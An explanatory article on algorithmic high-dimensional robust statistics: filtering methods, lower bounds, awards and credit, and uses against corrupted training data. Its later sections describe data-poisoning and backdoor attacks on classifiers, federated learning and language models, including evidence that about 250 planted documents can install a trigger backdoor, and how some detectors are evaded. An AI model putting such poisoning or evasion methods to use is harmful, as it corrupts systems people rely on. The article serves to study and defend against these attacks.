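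It does not cover distributions for which only the fourth moment is bounded. For these, *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications* (2026) gives an error of order ε^(3/4)d^(1/8). Ignoring constants, this is smaller than √ε only when d, the number of variables, is below 1/ε², which is 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

### What fast algorithms probably cannot do

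For Gaussian data under strong contamination, the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε), while the Tukey median's is of order ε. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, gave evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap.

They studied statistical query algorithms, a class that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. Such an algorithm queries the average of a bounded function over the distribution, such as the share of points whose first variable exceeds 2, and receives an answer correct to within a set tolerance. It has no access to individual data points. Filtering and most standard machine learning methods can work this way.

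In their proof, the adversary hides the damage in one secret direction v. At right angles to v, the data are Gaussian with mean zero. Along v, the true mean is not zero, but the adversary adds and deletes points until the first m moments match those of a Gaussian centred at zero. An algorithm can then either examine the moments of order m + 1, of which there are about d^(m+1), or guess v. Guessing fails because there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and along a wrong one the data look almost exactly Gaussian. The adversary can match more moments as ε shrinks, so any statistical query algorithm with an error of order ε needs more than polynomial time.

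This theorem applies only to statistical query algorithms, so it is evidence, but not proof, about algorithms in general. An algorithm that sees individual points can sometimes do much better. In the textbook example, each label records whether certain bits in a string have an odd or even sum, and the task is to work out which bits those are. No efficient statistical query algorithm can do this, but Gaussian elimination does it quickly if the labels contain no errors. A proof that covered every algorithm would also prove that P ≠ NP. The evidence has grown stronger since 2016, because researchers have found similar limits for two other broad classes of algorithm, including those based on sums of squares. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues summarize these results.

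The limit depends on the adversary being able to delete inliers. In Huber's model, where the adversary can only add points, Diakonikolas and co-authors found a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of order ε. The gap is also small in practice, since √log(1/ε) is 2.1 at ε = 0.01 and 3 at ε = 0.0001.

Another limit from the same paper, on sample size, matters more in practice. About d clean points are enough to estimate the variance in every direction to within a factor of two. With contamination, the fast methods known at the time needed about d², and the three authors gave statistical query evidence that this is unavoidable for fast methods even if ε shrinks slowly as d grows. For 1,000 variables, that means roughly a million points instead of a thousand.

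In *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025) present an estimator that needs only about d points, up to logarithmic factors, when contamination is very light. The contamination ε must be below about 1/√d, which is 1% for 10,000 variables. Above this level, they warn, their estimator "fails catastrophically".

### Speed, mixtures and privacy

Yu Cheng, Diakonikolas and Rong Ge cut the running time for robust mean estimation to little more than the time it takes to read the data. Depersin and Lecué did the same for heavy-tailed data in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019). *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) gave a similarly fast algorithm for clustering mixtures.

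Learning a contaminated mixture of k Gaussians that can overlap and have any shape was a harder problem. Ainesh Bakshi, Diakonikolas, He Jia and co-authors solved it in polynomial time for any fixed k, and Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra independently obtained a similar result. In *Robust Learning in High Dimension*, Jia (2024) describes the problem as the main open problem of several earlier papers.

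Robustness is also closely linked to privacy. Differential privacy requires an algorithm to add enough randomness that changing one person's record barely affects the distribution of its output. If an estimate hardly moves when an adversary alters many records, a little noise can hide any single record. Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei connected the two subjects in 2009, and Hopkins, Kamath and co-authors later gave a general way to turn robust estimators into private ones. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, shows that much the same algorithms handle contamination, heavy tails and privacy.

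Researchers have also begun to vary what the adversary can do. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination (2026)* considers outliers that are shifted copies of the inliers, as badly calibrated instruments might produce. Under this restriction, the error may go to zero with enough data. *Certifiable Near-Optimality (2026)* applies the strong contamination model outside statistics, to the problem of satisfying as many logical constraints as possible.

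### How statisticians responded

Some statisticians took up the new methods and improved them. In *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*, Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022) combined ideas from both 2016 groups. Their estimator reduces the dimension in rounds, as Lai, Rao and Vempala's does, and in each round discards points far from the geometric median.

Their estimator has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible, and the user does not have to know ε. Classical statisticians valued both properties, which were not goals of the 2016 papers. In their experiments, the estimator ran about as fast as the geometric median. Its error bound has an extra factor of √(log d), which they believe comes from their proof and not from the method.

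Bateni and colleagues also criticize most of their field's classical work for treating the dimension as a small constant, which they say made the mathematics easier but had little to do with many practical problems. By October 2026, the new work had extended to confidence sets, a traditional statistical topic. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) cites both the 2016 paper and the textbook by Diakonikolas and Kane.

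### Surveys, courses and a textbook

That textbook, *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, grew out of several years of explaining the subject. Diakonikolas and Kane expanded an invited chapter for a book on the analysis of algorithms into their 2019 survey, which replaced the long original proofs with one simplified account of filtering and the convex method. Other researchers now build on the textbook's version. Kamath takes his definition of stability from it, and Duchi and colleagues borrow a step of their proof. Diakonikolas has also organized workshops and given tutorials, according to ACM's *University of Wisconsin Professor Recognized for Breakthrough Techniques in Algorithm Design* (2025).

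Others also taught the subject. Jerry Li, another of the six authors, wrote a thesis on it and taught a course at the University of Washington, and Steinhardt published lecture notes. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science's *Presburger Award 2026* (2026), which announces a prize for young scientists, praises Kamath's expository and organizational work and calls him "a pioneer of algorithmic robust statistics".

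### Prizes and credit

In May 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Diakonikolas its Grace Murray Hopper Award for 2024, worth $35,000. The award goes to a young computer professional for a single major contribution made at age 35 or younger. ACM cited his new techniques for robustly estimating high-dimensional distributions and their "surprising variety of algorithmic applications".

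It also credited him and his collaborators with "the first efficient algorithms for learning the parameters of a high-dimensional distribution". Taken literally, that is wrong, since the plain average learns a mean efficiently from clean data. Their advance was to learn the parameters both efficiently and accurately from corrupted data.

In June 2026, the 2016 paper won the Gödel Prize, one of the highest honours in theoretical computer science, which all six authors share. SIGACT (2026), the ACM group that awards the prize jointly with the European association, honoured the paper mainly for settling whether a fast algorithm can learn from corrupted high-dimensional data without losing accuracy as the dimension grows, and for helping to launch a field. According to the University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath and collaborators awarded 2026 Gödel Prize* (2026), other publications had cited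 the paper more than 670 times by then.

The paper lists its authors alphabetically, as is usual in theoretical computer science, so Diakonikolas's name coming first doesn't show that he contributed most. His later record is a better guide to his part. He helped produce the statistical query limits, the sharper list-decoding for Gaussians, the first nearly linear-time algorithm and the 2024 theorem on sums of squares. Kane co-authored the first two, as well as the survey and the textbook. But Diakonikolas did not co-author the papers that brought list-decoding to high dimensions or sums of squares to robust estimation.

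Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, who released their algorithm in the same month of 2016, have no share in the Gödel Prize. This is at least partly because SIGACT's first reason for the award was an error that does not depend on the dimension d, while the error of their algorithm grows like √(log d). Specialists tend to give them more credit. Duchi and colleagues trace the field to both papers, and Kamath writes that the two together resolved the conflict between speed and accuracy.

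The publicity also makes the computational problem sound older than it is. The Allen School (2026), the computer science department where Li works, described it as open since the 1960s, and ACM used similar words. Tukey and Huber posed the statistical problem then, but computer scientists only began to treat polynomial time as the standard of efficiency in the mid-1960s. Tukey proposed his high-dimensional median in 1975, and the first proof that it is hard to compute dates from 1978.

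Steinhardt gave a more careful account in his 2021 introduction to a reprint of the paper in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that the revival centred on algorithmic questions "largely unaddressed by the earlier statistical work", although he noted that Donoho and Gasko had constructed several estimators with a similar aim. Statisticians had noticed the obstacle. Kamath quotes a 1997 retrospective in which Huber doubted that any of the recently proposed robust regression methods could handle a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Huber was asking for a practical program, however, while the 2016 authors asked whether any fast algorithm could come with a guarantee.

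## How much has this work changed machine learning from corrupted data?

The 2016 filter gave researchers a general way to look for bad training data, and the idea is now a common defence in research on data poisoning, where an attacker deliberately corrupts that data. It works well against some attacks on small models. There is little evidence that it can protect large language models, which an attacker may be able to poison with a few hundred documents.

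### Diakonikolas on machine learning

Diakonikolas wanted practical uses from the start. In *Paving the Way for Robust Machine Learning*, Blumenthal (2016) reports his view that in some circumstances 5% of a researcher's data may be corrupt, which could make standard machine learning techniques essentially useless. Diakonikolas called applying the new tools to real data "an equally important goal". His survey with Kane names two main applications: biological data, where outliers occur naturally, and data poisoning.

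Diakonikolas studies models whose training data are corrupt from the beginning. In a podcast interview summarized in TWIML AI's *High-Dimensional Robust Statistics with Ilias Diakonikolas* (2020), he distinguished this subject from the better-known research on adversarial attacks, which mostly assumes that developers train a model on clean data and an attacker later feeds it doctored inputs.

He also said that practical use was held back because the algorithms rely on spectral methods (calculations with eigenvectors), which were less automatic than machine learning practitioners wanted. Many real problems are also non-convex, so gradient descent, the standard way to train a model by small steps that reduce its error, is not guaranteed to find the best solution. He expected this to change soon.

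In the interview, Diakonikolas also discussed his work on learning from data with wrong labels. In the model he studied, a random process flips each label with a probability that can vary from point to point but stays below a fixed limit. He and his co-authors found an efficient way to learn a linear rule from such data, whatever the distribution of the points. They proved that gradient descent alone fails at this task but solves part of the problem each time, so their algorithm runs it again on what is left. This noise is milder than strong contamination because it changes only the labels, and does so at random.

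### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), written by five of the 2016 paper's six authors and Jacob Steinhardt, had already tried to make filtering more automatic. Its method wraps around an existing learning algorithm and uses the gradient of each training point, a vector that records how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the error on that point. Training normally stops when the gradients average to about zero. Outliers can distort the result only by shifting that average, so the task becomes estimating a mean robustly.

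1. Fit the model to all the data in the usual way.
2. Compute each point's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Filter the gradients: score each point by the square of its gradient along the direction of most variation, called the top singular direction, and remove the highest scores.
4. Refit the model and repeat.

Suppose each point has 81 variables, each +1 or −1 at random, and the value to predict, y, equals the first variable. An adversary replaces 10% of the data with outliers whose first variable is 9, whose other variables are 0, and whose y is −1. The best linear fit then predicts 0 for every point, because the outliers cancel the inliers' relationship between the first variable and y (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0).

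Every prediction is now off by exactly 1, every point lies 9 units from the inliers' centre, and every gradient has length 9, so none of these measurements distinguishes the outliers from the inliers. But the gradient's first component is −1 for each inlier and +9 for each outlier. Sever gives each inlier a score of 1 and each outlier a score of 81, removes the outliers, and recovers the correct rule.

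If the inliers' gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, Sever stops where the average gradient on clean data is at most of order σ√ε, however many parameters the model has. The average error is then close to the lowest possible if the problem is convex, but for a neural network this means only that small changes to the parameters would not help much.

The researchers tested Sever on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron. With 1% outliers, its error under the worst attack was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences and 3% on clean data. Sever only slightly outperformed the best alternative on a drug-design task with 10% outliers, where its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 on clean data.

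With 3% outliers in the spam data, Sever's error rose to 13.5%. In six of 48 attacks, Sever missed some outliers because the model at first classified them correctly, which made their gradients zero. A third round of removal cut the error to at most 7.4%. But the researchers added that round after seeing the failure, and someone facing an unknown attack would not know how many rounds to run.

The theory does not explain these results. For this type of classifier, the guarantee requires about d/ε points. The spam data has 5,116 variables, so it would need roughly 500,000 points, more than 100 times what the researchers had. They also removed a fixed share of the points in each round instead of using the filter from the proof. Both tasks used linear models, but poisoning also threatens neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu showed this in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*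 (2022) with attacks that lower a network's overall accuracy.

### Guarantees against every attack

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounded the damage from any attack on a particular dataset, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that someone thought to try. The defender discards points outside an allowed region, such as those too far from the centre of their class, and then fits a linear classifier to the rest.

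For any classifier, the attacker's points can add at most ε times the loss at the worst allowed point. The algorithm looks for the classifier that minimizes the loss on clean data plus this amount. Training picks the classifier with the lowest loss on the combined data, so its loss on that data cannot exceed this minimum, whatever the attacker does. The worst points found during the search also form an actual attack, which shows how tight the bound is.

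With 30% poisoned data, the researchers certified an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried pushed either error above 4%. Film reviews were much harder to defend, because an attacker can hide poisoned data in their many irrelevant variables. Adding only 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

The certificates are approximate because they assume that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that discarding outliers hardly changes the clean data. The 7% and 10% figures also assume that the defender knows the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on digits to 40%. A robust estimate of the mean might help here. The same three researchers then found ways past several common outlier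 detectors in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). The Sever experiments on spam used their attacks.

### Planted examples in neural networks

Sever and the certificates both limit a model's average error. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants that error to stay low, because the model is meant to behave normally unless its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

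Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the spectral idea to find the planted training examples. They applied it to learned representations, the vectors of internal features that a trained network computes for each image. It failed on raw images because ordinary pictures of the same thing vary too much, but a trained network amplifies whatever helps to predict the label. A trigger strongly predicts the label, so the vectors for planted images end up far from the others. The method takes the vectors for all images with one label, scores them along the top singular direction, removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

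The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Planted images equal in number to 5% of one class often made the network misclassify about 90% or more of the test images that contained the trigger. After the researchers filtered the data and retrained the network, this error rate was usually within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In one trial, 57 of the 250 planted images remained after filtering, but the rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

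Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods designed to protect overall accuracy, a family that includes Sever. These methods did not reliably find the planted examples.

They proved that their method works if the means of the planted and clean groups are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ bounds the standard deviation within each group. For ε = 0.05, the required gap is about 11σ. They hoped attackers would find it hard to avoid leaving such a gap.

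*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) undercut that hope a year later by testing the spectral method on planted images whose representations were close to those of ordinary images in the same class. In most trials, the method found none of the 100 planted images among 800, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

The method is still used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it to screen data held by separate participants in a shared training run. A survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), lists it and 2019 work by Diakonikolas and co-authors among the defences against poisoning.

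### When data are scarce

The 2017 tests of filtering used 1,000 points per variable. Modern datasets often have far fewer, and some have fewer points than variables. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2025) compared the main methods under these conditions.

On data with 500 points, 500 variables and 10% outliers, the plain average was off from the true mean by 2.47. The original filter was off by 13.49, and quantum entropy scoring, a newer related method that checks many directions at once, was off by 20.81.

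The cause was the filter's stopping threshold, here a variance of about 1.7. With as many variables as points, even clean Gaussian data will by chance have a variance of about 4 in some direction. The variance therefore stayed above the threshold, and the filter kept deleting points until few remained. By the same formula, the threshold becomes reasonable only at about 5,500 points.

After Anderson and Phillips corrected the threshold to allow for chance, the filter's error fell to 1.07 and quantum entropy scoring's to 1.04, about as good as averaging the inliers alone. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, which has no such threshold, had an error of 1.14 without correction.

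The researchers tested the corrected filter on real data, using 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland. They had four language models turn each use of the word into a vector, and replaced some of these vectors with ones for "field" meaning a subject of study. The filter failed badly on all four models' vectors, probably because it requires the inliers' covariance, which nobody knows for such data.

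Quantum entropy scoring almost matched the average of the clean vectors, but only with an extra rule that stopped it after it removed twice the expected share of outliers. A much older method also beat the plain average. It splits the data into ten groups, averages each, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the ten averages. On vectors from image models, these two were the only methods that clearly beat the plain average even when data were plentiful, so scarce data cannot be the filter's only problem.

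### Averaging updates from many devices

The theory fits one part of machine learning, federated learning, almost exactly. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Each computes an update from its own data, and a server averages the updates. Each update is a vector with one dimension for each model parameter, and a malicious participant can send any vector.

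An error that grows with the square root of the number of parameters is useless in federated learning, since that factor is 1,000 for a model with only a million parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) therefore built training protocols on the new robust estimators.

Computing time then became a problem again. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) point out that finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes about d³ steps, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters. Practical versions cut the vectors into short pieces and filter each piece separately. By Pythagoras, the errors of 1,000 equally affected pieces combine to about 32 times the error of one, so the factor √d returns. An attack that exploited this, with 20% of the updates corrupt, reduced accuracy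 in several tests from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, used a fast randomized procedure to estimate the direction in which updates vary most, which removed the need to split the updates into pieces. Their method also does not require advance knowledge of how much honest updates vary. Above 8,000 dimensions, it was more than 300 times faster than earlier filtering. It limited the damage from all ten attacks they tried, including the one from 2023, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. They call it the first method with a nearly linear running time and a dimension-independent error. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge had achieved both in theory, but with semidefinite programs, which are harder to use during training.

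Honest participants can also look like outliers when their data differ. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proves that training converges only to within a fixed error, which grows with the differences between honest participants. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might achieve its aim without moving the average update much at any step.

### A few hundred documents

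Language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

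Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

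Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text also depends on how far training has progressed.

Even so, the result exposes a gap in what robust statistics can guarantee. The theory measures an attacker's strength by ε, and an ε of 0.0000016 should be almost harmless. Sever's error bound, for example, is proportional to √ε, which is about 0.0013. A model with a backdoor can easily satisfy that bound. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the model fails on every such prompt, its average error rises by only 0.0001 percentage points. If ordinary text never contains the trigger, the average error does not change. A bound on average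 error ensures that the poisoned model is nearly as good as a clean one on ordinary inputs, which the attacker also wants.

### Can learned representations close the gap?

A defender could apply the same tools to a quantity that the trigger does change. The Sever paper suggested learning a representation in which outliers stand out, and Tran and colleagues showed that a network trained on poisoned images may learn such a representation on its own. The experiments with the word "field" also suggest that robust methods can work on the internal vectors of language models.

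Those experiments involved much larger shares of bad data, however. At 0.00016%, the formula σ√(6/ε) gives a sufficient gap of more than 1,900 standard deviations between planted and ordinary documents, though the method might succeed with a smaller one. A defender could also sort the documents into groups first. If all 250 planted documents fell into a group of 5,000, they would make up 5% of it, and the sufficient gap would return to 11σ. But the defender would have to group them together without knowing the trigger.

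Work from 2026 gives more reason for doubt than confidence. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that training sets are too large for people to check and that removing poisoned data later may require retraining from scratch. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), other researchers have found that planted text can get through realistic web-collection pipelines and that the trigger need not appear explicitly in the training data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data.

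Many people who need to check a model cannot filter its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has a released model but neither its training data nor a clean model for comparison. This auditor must look for signs of poisoning in the model itself.
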